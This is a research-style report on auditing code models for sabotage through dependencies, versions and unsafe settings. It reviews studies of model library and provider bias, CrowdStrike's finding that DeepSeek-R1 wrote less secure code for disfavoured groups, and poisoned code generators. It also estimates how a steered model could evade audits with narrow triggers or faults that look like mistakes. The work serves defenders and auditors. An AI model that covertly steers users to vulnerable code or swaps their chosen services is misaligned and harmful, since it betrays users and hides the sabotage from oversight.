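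The size of the gap is also uncertain because Shaw's program counted too few resources in some formats. It found only about one per file in the models' CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which inflates their findings per resource. The undercount probably also put many of these files in the smallest size group, where the gap was widest. In Terraform, where the count was most reliable, the models' files had 4.60 findings per resource, 1.7 times the 2.75 in people's files. But the models' Terraform files were about ten times as long, and longer files tend to have fewer findings per resource, so comparing files of similar length might show a larger gap. About 18% of the findings with a severity rating were high or critical.

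In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write 3,570 Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. With no security instructions in the prompt, the three commercial models produced 11 files that passed Trivy and none that passed Checkov, out of at most 510 attempts. When the prompt included the exact checks, Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy 92.5% of the time and Checkov 23.1%, while GPT-5.4 passed them 16.4% and 1.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy about twice as often when the prompt gave only general security advice.

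A file failed Checkov if it had a single finding. The most common findings included missing event notifications and missing copies of data in a second region, which would not expose anything to an attacker. The Checkov rates therefore make the files look more dangerous than they are. In an earlier result from *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), 8.4% of CloudFormation templates met the security rules. If that test was equally strict, its rate also makes the templates look more dangerous than they are.

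Giving the models the scanners' output helped them fix some faults. GPT-5.4's Trivy pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4% after one revision, but its Checkov pass rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. Vargas and colleagues suggest that Trivy's findings tend to concern one resource, while Checkov's often require a change to the design.

Two studies looked at Ansible, a tool for setting up servers. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for one configuration each, without mentioning security. All 16 configurations had security weaknesses, and none used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords. But the models did only slightly worse than people. The published scores average about 0.60 for the models' configurations and 0.64 for 119 human ones, on a scale where 1 is best.

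*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 89 requests designed to draw out insecure answers, for Ansible and the similar tool Puppet. Only 7% of the answers were secure. The study looked for faults including missing integrity checks and unencrypted downloads, which are close to several lines in the table. Both models are now old, and requests such as one for a weak password-hashing method provide little evidence about ordinary use.

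Evidence from real projects shows a smaller difference. For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 proposed changes to infrastructure code. They estimate that 14.2% of changes that developers submitted but that had traces of an agent broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of changes with no such traces. The estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. For changes openly attributed to agents, the figure was 9.5%. Projects also sometimes need broader permissions.

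### Where measurements are missing

Searches found no published rate of insecure settings in model-written Dockerfiles or GitHub Actions workflows. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* states that generated Dockerfiles often copy common public practice instead of hardened settings, but gives no figure. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) covers 8,031 proposed changes in which agents edited files of the type that workflows use, and measures whether the automated runs succeeded. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found hard-coded passwords and outdated dependencies among the problems in 945 build files that agents had changed. These problems are similar, but the files are of a different kind.

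Figures also seem to be missing for how often models suggest extra package indexes, unchecked downloads, enabled install scripts and tool servers. An organisation can measure this itself with prompts that describe only what the software should do. It should count the share of answers that contain each unsafe line, and compare that share with the share in its own existing files of similar size and format.

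## Telling a steered model from a mistaken one

A vulnerable version or an invented package name is very weak evidence of sabotage, because ordinary models make the same mistakes. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to choose the same outdated releases, and the models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* invented many of the same package names. An auditor who treated either fault as a sign of sabotage would have to accuse nearly every supplier.

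A suggestion counts as evidence only if a steered model would make it more often than an ordinary one:

```
weight of evidence = rate in a steered model / rate in an ordinary model
```

If an ordinary model picks a vulnerable version 40% of the time and a steered one 45%, each vulnerable version multiplies the odds of steering by 1.125, and each safe version multiplies them by about 0.92. If a steered model instead names an attacker's package in 5% of its answers and an ordinary model does so in 0.01%, one appearance of that package multiplies the odds by 500. But if only one model in 10,000 is steered this way, the probability of steering after that appearance is still about 5%. The auditor therefore has to see even a distinctive suggestion more than once before concluding that a model is steered, and has to measure the ordinary rate on other models.

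### Libraries and cloud providers that ordinary models favour

Ordinary models have strong preferences that can look like paid placement. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and asked for code that used an external library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it, and they never used Polars, a fast-growing alternative to the data library pandas. The models also made odd choices without any attacker involved. When asked 100 times to start a database project, Qwen-2.5-Coder once imported TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

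Those models are now old, but newer ones can favor a single tool just as strongly. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that Claude Fable always chose GitHub Actions when it named a tool for automated builds, and Stripe when it named one for payments.

Twist and colleagues found little agreement between the libraries that models recommended and the ones they used. A model may therefore recommend one package and install another without having been steered, so asking it which library it recommends doesn't settle whether its choice is suspicious.

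Cloud services show a similar pattern. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 30 kinds of task that need an outside service or library. For speech recognition, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its programs, which is hard to explain as loyalty to a supplier or a government. Market share explains only some of the preferences. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the cloud-hosting programs.

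In 2% of answers to prompts that contained existing code, the same models replaced a service that the user had already chosen, mostly when the user had asked them to debug the code or translate it into another language. In one case, Gemini-1.5-Flash replaced a free speech tool with a paid Google service while fixing an unrelated bug. In a small user study, 87% of participants did not notice such a change. An auditor should expect some silent substitutions from any model, even though they look suspicious.

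Some models do favour their own supplier. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, compared ten models from companies with a cloud business, or close ties to one, with three models that had no such connection:

```
excess preference = model's rate − average rate of the comparison models
```

Six of the ten models chose their own supplier's services significantly more often than the comparison models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess, at 18.8 percentage points, which rose to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent. Early choices also carried over to later, unrelated files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in its first file, about 90% of the service choices in those later files were also Google's.

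Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. A supplier's training data may contain many good examples of its own products. But their method would also work for a sabotage audit, with the suspect package in place of the supplier's services. The comparison models show how often an ordinary model would pick that package for the same tasks.

### Four signs and their innocent explanations

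| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A rare package with no technical advantage | A document in the prompt recommends it, or its description closely matches the task | Remove the documents, reword the task and compare the rate with other models' |
| A name that no other model gives | Many invented names come from only one model | See whether the name returns across different tasks and wordings |
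| A change tied to who the user appears to be | Any change to the prompt or project can alter the answer | Change only the identity, and include several neutral identities |
| A suggestion made before someone registers or compromises the package | Attackers collect the names that models invent, and they target popular packages | Compare with the rate for other models' suggestions, using dated records |

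A model can suggest a rare or even malicious package without anyone having altered the model, as the PromptMink campaign showed. The auditor should first repeat the task without tools, project files, rule files or Skills. If the package disappears, something the auditor removed probably caused the suggestion. If it remains, the preference comes from the weights or, for a hosted model, possibly from the supplier's hidden instructions.

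Most of the names invented in the 2024 measurements were given by a single model, so it is normal for an invented name to come from only one model. Ordinary inventions also often come back when the same prompt is repeated, so repeating it is not a good test. A name is more suspicious if it returns for differently worded tasks that have little in common. The auditor should also test the model's close relatives, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. If the original gives the same name, the fine-tuning did not cause it.

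Suggestions that change with the user are the sign of steering most people would look for, but they have many innocent causes. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues described the user to two models as one of 18 people who differed in nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, these descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on programming problems by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS-120B's. Neither model showed a consistent pattern in security flaws. The problems were algorithm puzzles, so the results may not apply to package choices.

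Two companies could also receive different packages because their existing code differs, even if the model treats both companies alike. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four coding agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs, on matters such as how to name a field. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The same probably happens with tools, since Claude Fable's top choice changed in 13 of Amplifying's 20 categories when the project used different technology.

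Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing one character in a prompt could turn a secure answer into a vulnerable one. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt, DeepSeek-Coder left out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Adding a company's name is a larger change, so it could also make the code less secure even if nobody has steered the model.

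The auditor should keep the tasks and the repository fixed and change only the phrase that identifies the user. The neutral phrases used for comparison should have the same form and position as the suspect phrase. If the suspect phrase is "a bank in Taiwan", the neutral phrases might be a bank in Portugal, a hospital in Taiwan and an invented bank. The result is worth investigating only if the model's suggestions under the suspect phrase differ more from those under the neutral phrases than the latter differ from one another.

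Slopsquatters register package names that models invent by mistake, so a model can suggest a name before anyone registers it without having been steered. *The Range Shrinks* reports a registration rate of about 1% in six months. At that rate, an audit that collects 500 invented names should expect about five to be registered in that time.

A registration is stronger evidence of steering if the model gives the name only in a narrow context that an outsider would be unlikely to try. For example, a model might invent a name only for prompts that mention one company's internal project, and somebody might register it a week later. The auditor would still have to rule out a leak from the audit or from the company's own use of the model.

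Compromises are even easier to predict by accident, because models recommend popular packages and attackers prefer to compromise them. An exact version number is slightly stronger evidence of steering if the model gives it before the release exists, but models often invent version numbers, and the next number in a series is easy to guess. To be able to prove later what the model suggested and when, the auditor can give a third party a hash of each day's records, which doesn't reveal the package names.

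### Shifting versions slightly

An attacker who controls a model could make it choose vulnerable versions a little more often for certain users. Suppose the rate rises from 40% to 45% in one context. The number of suggestions that an auditor needs from each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025
  ≈ 1,530
```

Here *p₁* is 0.40 and *p₂* is 0.45. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor needs about 1,530 suggestions with the suspect context and another 1,530 without it.

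These suggestions must be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt usually are not, so new prompts are more useful than repeats. If each prompt supplies *m* suggestions with correlation *r*, the auditor needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many suggestions in total. With five suggestions per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement triples to about 4,600 per group.

An auditor who tests many contexts needs more suggestions from each one. At the 5% threshold, an auditor who tests 120 harmless contexts should expect about six false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 120 near 5% requires a stricter threshold and about 3,700 independent suggestions per context.

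An auditor can do better by checking each package separately. The overall rise of five points might come from one package that makes up 5% of suggestions and goes from always safe to always vulnerable. Ten independent suggestions of that package in each context would reveal the change. A shift spread over hundreds of packages would remain hidden, but it would help the attacker less, because it adds only five vulnerable choices per hundred and many programs never run the vulnerable code.

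### Naming one package rarely

An attacker could instead make the model suggest a malicious package that the attacker controls. Installing it would put the attacker's code directly on the user's machine, but the package's name is distinctive, and the registry keeps a record of its releases.

Suppose the package appears in 1 of 20 answers in one context, and that context makes up 1% of prompts. It then appears in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of all answers, or 1 in 2,000. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs:

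```
random prompts:            ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 6,000
prompts in that context:   ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05)   ≈ 59
```

Knowing the context reduces the number of prompts needed about a hundredfold. But the auditor usually has to guess it, and testing 100 guesses with 59 prompts each takes 5,900 prompts, about as many as random testing. Guessing therefore saves work only if the auditor can keep the list of guesses short. An organisation can start with its own name, industry, country, internal project names and typical code.

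Random prompts also work only if some of them contain the context that triggers the steering. Public programming questions rarely mention the user's employer, so 6,000 of them could all miss a trigger based on a company's name. This is another reason to use the organisation's own tickets as prompts, or at least to add realistic details to public questions.

A run of 6,000 prompts will produce many harmless packages that appear only once, so the auditor may overlook the package even when it appears. The auditor can set aside those that other models also suggest for the same tasks, then look up the age, owner and purpose of the rest. For each remaining package, the auditor should run the original prompt another 59 times. If the model names the package in 5% of answers to that prompt, there is a 95% chance that the package will appear at least once in those 59 runs.

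A comparison can then show whether the context affects how often the model suggests the package. Suppose the auditor runs 59 new prompts in the suspect context and 590 outside it, and the model suggests the package three times, all in the suspect context. If context had no effect, the chance of all three being in the suspect context would be about 1 in 1,400. These roughly 650 answers provide stronger evidence than the version test would be expected to provide with more than 3,000. The auditor must choose both the package and the context before running these prompts, because a search through thousands of packages will turn up some striking coincidences.

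### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known public evidence that a model gives some users worse code comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which the security company CrowdStrike published on 20 November 2025. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 50 coding tasks. It varied the system prompt by adding phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model answered each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all.

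CrowdStrike ran the model from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not affect the results. A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

With no added phrase, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

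CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected its code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for the Islamic State militant group also had nearly twice as many flaws as usual in CrowdStrike's tests. This fits the explanation, and the model may write worse code for any group it has learned to associate with negative qualities.

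Chance and selection could explain part of the result. Uren (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the 27% figure covers one very specific scenario, and suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case. If all 250 answers in each group were independent, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence when there are 120 phrases to choose from. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not give each phrase's rate or mention any correction for testing so many.

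The scoring could also have favoured some groups. Gupta and colleagues found that up to 65% of answers referred to the user's background. If DeepSeek's answers mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong, those words could have affected the judge's scores. An auditor can avoid this by removing such references before scoring, or by using a test that needs no judgement, such as looking up package versions.

An attempt at replication failed. A researcher posting as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a control in several ways:

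| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks with five answers each, scored from 1 to 5 by a language model | No noticeable difference |
| Yes-or-no questions about particular weaknesses | No noticeable difference |
| Tests of general coding ability | The model solved problems normally, and refused only when the prompt described the company as affiliated with a terrorist group |
| 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark, checked by static analysis | No noticeable difference |

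These results do not refute CrowdStrike. With 100 answers per group, the first test would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Its baseline was also very different. About 85% of answers were vulnerable even without a trigger, gersonkroiz confirmed, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike had not published enough detail for an exact replication, and the researchers had no background in security.

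Booz Allen found similar results for other Chinese models, so the effect may be real in some of them, but its size in DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

CrowdStrike scored the security of the code but gave no figures for the packages or versions that the model suggested. Its design would suit a dependency audit that used 50 tasks requiring packages and replaced the judge with a lookup of every package name and version. With 250 answers per phrase, such an audit would probably detect a package that appeared in 5% of answers for one group, but it would be far too small to detect a rise in vulnerable versions from 40% to 45%.

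### What an audit report may claim

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One bad suggestion | The model made this suggestion on this date |
| The same fault in several unrelated models | The fault is common and does not indicate steering |
| A repeated preference that other models lack, with no documents or tools in use | The model has an unexplained preference |
| A difference between users that exceeds the differences between neutral identities and recurs with new prompts | The model treats these users differently, for an unknown reason |
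| A malicious package that recurs only in a narrow context, and only in this model | Someone probably arranged the suggestion |
| Training examples or internal records that show who added the behaviour | A named person or organisation arranged it |

For any claim beyond the first two rows, the report should list every context and identity the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell the result of one planned test from the best of a hundred. A confirmed rise from 40% to 45% in vulnerable versions belongs in the fourth row, however small its p-value, because a larger sample makes the difference more certain but doesn't explain it.

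Evidence that someone arranged a suggestion does not show that the supplier did. An outsider could have poisoned the training data, or someone could have uploaded an altered copy of the model. If the auditor's copy came from a third party, the auditor should run the same prompts on the supplier's official release. If the official release never suggests the package, the main suspect is whoever altered the copy. If it does, the source could still be the supplier, one of its employees or an outsider who poisoned the training data.

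An organisation can act before it knows whether a model was steered or mistaken. It should block a malicious package as soon as an inspection confirms what the package does, and persistent differences in what a model suggests to different users are reason enough to stop using it for sensitive work. An accusation of sabotage needs stronger evidence than either decision.

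## Whether bad dependencies are quieter than flawed code

Someone who controls a code model can make it write flawed code, or sound code that relies on an old version, a malicious package or an unsafe setting. Bad dependencies probably attract less attention in code review than flawed code, but a malicious package is easier to find and trace later. An old version is easy to find, but it is almost impossible to prove that it was chosen deliberately. Sabotage can therefore go undetected as sabotage either because nobody notices the fault or because somebody notices it and takes it for a mistake.

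The photograph script could have any of the four problems. It could encrypt every picture with the same hardcoded key, pin `cryptography==41.0.3`, import an image helper that the attacker publishes, or come with a Dockerfile that adds a second registry.

| Stage | Flaw in the code | Old vulnerable version | Attacker's package | Unsafe setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Exposed, because reviewers read these lines | Quiet, because a version number looks routine | Quiet, because reviewers see only a name and a working call | Partly exposed, because the line is visible but often has a legitimate use |
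| Tests | Quiet, because few tests try hostile input | Quiet, because the old release works | Quiet if the package does its job | Quiet, because the build succeeds |
| Static analysis | Partly exposed, because scanners find some kinds of flaw | Quiet, because scanners read code and not versions | Quiet unless the scanner also reads the package | Exposed if a rule covers the setting |
| SCA | Quiet, because SCA does not read the project's own logic | Exposed, because the version matches a public record | Quiet until someone reports the package | Quiet, because the package list does not show it |
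| Installation | Quiet, because there is nothing to install | Exposed to a list of approved versions | Exposed to a list of approved packages | Exposed if the organisation forces its own settings |
| Operation | Quiet until someone exploits it | Quiet until someone exploits it, which any attacker can try | Exposed when the package contacts the attacker or does damage | Quiet until someone uses the opening |
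| Later investigation | Hard to find, and looks like a mistake | Easy to find, and looks like a mistake | Easy to find, and hard to explain innocently | Easy to find, and usually looks like a mistake |

A single check can be enough to catch a bad dependency, so counting the stages where it goes unnoticed doesn't settle whether it is quieter than flawed code. An organisation that runs SCA and acts on the alerts will catch the old version, even if it looked routine in review. Researchers have measured how often reviewers and scanners find flawed code and how long malicious packages stay online. Most of the other entries are inferred from what each check examines.

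### What reviewers notice

Reviewers read the code the model wrote but seldom open the packages it imports. A malicious package can also work as advertised. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes nine packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, in which about 99% of the code worked as promised. The harmful part was about 20 lines among thousands. The database packages would start crashing programs only in 2027 or 2028, and then at random, so the crashes would resemble ordinary bugs.

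A package can also be harmless during an audit and change afterwards, as happened with PromptMink's bait and litellm.

But developers also accept planted flaws that they can see. The best evidence is now dated. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Ten used a code generator that the researchers had poisoned, ten used a poisoned autocomplete tool, and ten used no AI tool.

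| Planted flaw | Accepted from the generator | Same kind of flaw without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query open to injection | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command run with `shell=True` | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All ten people who used the generator, including four who worked in security, accepted at least one planted flaw. The weak mode and `shell=True` are single options in a function call, much like an unsafe setting, and developers rarely chose them on their own. The poisoned generator made no difference to the database query, which nearly everyone got wrong anyway. The groups were small and the model is outdated, so the exact percentages mean little today.

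There seems to be no published study of whether developers notice an unfamiliar package, so the claim that reviewers overlook bad packages more often than bad code is an inference. The closest result is from the small user study in *The Invisible Hand*, where most participants missed a swapped service. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers accepted suggestions more readily when a task was either very familiar or very unfamiliar. Someone doing an unfamiliar task is also unlikely to know which package people normally use for it.

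The evidence is better for agents, at least on old versions, because the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested installed every vulnerable release that a project pinned.

An old version also looks like a mistake that every model makes, but how well this hides sabotage depends on how people use the model. Without lookup tools, the models that Wang and colleagues tested exposed about half of all tasks to a known vulnerability when they wrote versions beside the imports. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* found that agents picked versions with known vulnerabilities only 2.46% of the time in real code submissions. With so few innocent mistakes, an increase of a few percentage points from sabotage would stand out more.

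### How often checks find a planted flaw

Flawed code is harder to hide than it was a few years ago, because AI reviewers can read every line of a change. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 exploitable bugs planted in maintenance work on real software, and that the projects' own tests did not help. The reviewers had instructions to look for exploitable memory errors, so a general review might catch fewer.

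A competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave a similar result. According to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' AI systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. The systems in the previous year's semifinal had found 37%. Since 54 is a combined total, any one system may have found fewer.

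Static analysis does much worse. In *Poison with Style*, Meta's scanner CodeShield missed every planted flaw of three kinds in the poisoned model's output and found 75% of a fourth kind. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), the scanner Semgrep missed many planted samples and wrongly flagged 91 of 1,200 clean ones, but did better than the other detection methods in the study.

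Scanners also miss many flaws that nobody tried to hide. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL found 34% of the flaws in ordinary vulnerable code written by AI, and Semgrep found 54%. An alert can also disappear without the flaw being fixed. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) found that plausible rewrites that kept a real flaw removed the CodeQL alert in 26.2% of 172 cases, while plain refactoring never did.

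A saboteur who controls the model can also try more than once. In *CyberDual*, between 9% and 14% of the planted bugs still worked after review, depending on the reviewer. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten bugs survived would be:

```
at 9% each:    1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 0.61
at 14% each:   1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78
```

The reviewer would still catch most of the ten. But each one they caught would look like an ordinary bug, so the developer would probably fix it and keep using the model.

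*Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and a public advisory about the flaw. These were ordinary flaws in code that anyone could read. Fewer people would read the code if a flaw were planted in one company's private codebase, but nobody has measured how long such flaws last. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which covers 2022 to 2025, found that defects introduced by AI persisted longer when review was shallow.

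The same study found that people still wrote most security-critical configuration themselves. A sabotaged model would therefore have had fewer chances to plant an unsafe setting than to plant a flaw in routine code. Agents probably write more of that configuration now.

### How long a malicious package stays online

The best argument that bad dependencies are easier to notice than flawed code is that a malicious public package has to go unnoticed by everyone who scans the registry and everyone else who installs it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious litellm releases were online for 2 hours 32 minutes and the telnyx ones for 3 hours 42 minutes. Thirteen users reported litellm, the first after 79 minutes.

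PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious litellm releases in those few hours, about three times the estimate cited earlier. It calculates that 40% to 50% of litellm installs did not pin a version and so fetched the newest one.

PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of the year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. PyPI's *Safety and security engineer year in review* (2024) shows the time malware spent online falling from months to hours. The 2025 figures measure time from when someone reports a package, so they leave out the time before anyone notices it.

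Any average also leaves out malware that nobody has found, and some packages have lasted for years:

- The nine NuGet packages appeared in 2023 and 2024. Socket reported them in November 2025, and they were still online when Pandya wrote about them.
- A PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials lasted from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, according to *CHASE* (2026).
- *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 malicious PyPI packages, found in three months, that neither OSV nor the security company Snyk had listed.

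Automated detectors score well partly because most malware doesn't use evasion techniques. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on npm packages, and the best had an F1 score of about 96%. But 80.3% of the malware used no evasion. Average detection across the tools was only about 52% both for malware that checked its environment before acting and for malware built to resist analysis. Code-analysis tools also don't read the parts of packages that contained 21% of the malware. A patient attacker would probably evade detection more often than these averages suggest.

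A package that only one sabotaged model recommends, and only to a few customers, would have few victims to report it. Scanners would still check it, because they read new uploads whether or not anyone installs them.

Waiting before installing a new release blocks many short attacks. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published with stolen credentials. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. By default, pnpm now waits a day, although it accepts a newer release if no older one fits. In an earlier count, cited in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

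Past attacks may be a poor guide, though. insanitybit (2025) objects in *On dependency cooldowns* that nobody knows how long attacks would go unnoticed if everyone waited to install new releases. Scanners would still find some malware even if nobody had installed it. But an attacker who controls a model can leave a package on the registry for months before the model first suggests it.

A list of approved packages helps when an agent adds a package for the first time, but a lockfile doesn't. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that a waiting period for new releases doesn't stop old versions with known flaws, because they passed it long ago.

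### What an investigator finds later

After an incident, an organisation can search all its lockfiles and install logs for a package name in minutes. Finding a subtle flaw that a model wrote into many programs would require rereading them. A second registry is also easy to search for, because its address appears in the configuration. A disabled certificate check is easy to find too, but it doesn't identify anyone.

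The registry also keeps a public record of when a package appeared and which account published it, and some records remain after the package is deleted. Xygeni's *Risky Business* describes attackers who withdrew their own npm packages, and npm's records still showed that the publisher had withdrawn them and when.

However, the account name can mislead. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of axios, a popular JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's account. Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to Voss. The registry record gave investigators a starting point, but on its own it pointed to the maintainer, who was a victim of the attack.

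Removing a malicious package also doesn't always make it unavailable. Go usually downloads packages through a proxy that keeps copies of them. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) found that at least 99.4% of the malicious Go packages that had disappeared from GitHub were still available from the proxy. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 malicious versions after the researchers reported them. For Python, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main download mirrors. A sabotaged model could therefore keep recommending a package after its official removal, and some attempts to install it would still succeed.

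Software composition analysis (SCA) can list every project that uses an old package version, but the version number does not show an investigator who wanted it there or why. The old version is of little use to a saboteur, though. Its flaws are public, so defenders can patch them and other criminals can exploit them, and many programs never run the vulnerable code.

### Which form suits which attacker

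A state that wants lasting access would probably do best with a flaw in the target's own code. Such a flaw has no public registry entry and no other victims, and it looks like an accident. Measurements partly support this view, since ordinary flaws stay undisclosed for years and static analysis misses many planted ones. The claim that a planted flaw would last as long as an ordinary one is inferred rather than measured, and the rates at which AI reviewers catch flaws count against it.

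A package could reach many more targets, but many more people could also notice it. Yang and colleagues recount the case of xz Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. An attacker made honest contributions for years, then hid a backdoor in test files and activated it through a script that appeared only in the published release files. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in 2024. The attacker had avoided the code that reviewers normally read, but an engineer investigating slow logins found the backdoor by chance, which ended the operation. A vulnerable old version would suit a state attacker poorly, because a routine upgrade would remove the flaw.

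**A criminal who wants quick theft** should prefer a malicious package, and the evidence for this comes mostly from measurements. A malicious package can steal credentials as soon as it installs, while a flaw or an old version still has to be found and exploited on each victim's system. The package is easier to notice, but the speed of the attack can make up for that. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers published 84 malicious package files within six minutes in May 2026. Tenable, another security company, reports about 50,000 downloads of one malicious npm package before its removal. But these attackers didn't need to sabotage a model, because stealing a maintainer's credentials or registering a package name that models already invent takes much less work.

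For a supplier that wants to protect its reputation, having its model recommend a specific bad package is the riskiest option. If no other model recommends that package, comparing models will expose the pattern, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the test. Old versions and common unsafe settings would be easier to explain away, but they offer the least useful access. Flawed code falls between the two because it can be aimed at a particular target and still pass for an error.

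No measurement shows that a supplier could hide bad dependencies more easily than flawed code, because there is no confirmed case to study. To go unnoticed, a supplier would also have to restrict the behaviour to very few users, since CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek-R1 drew press coverage even though the rise in flawed code was modest.
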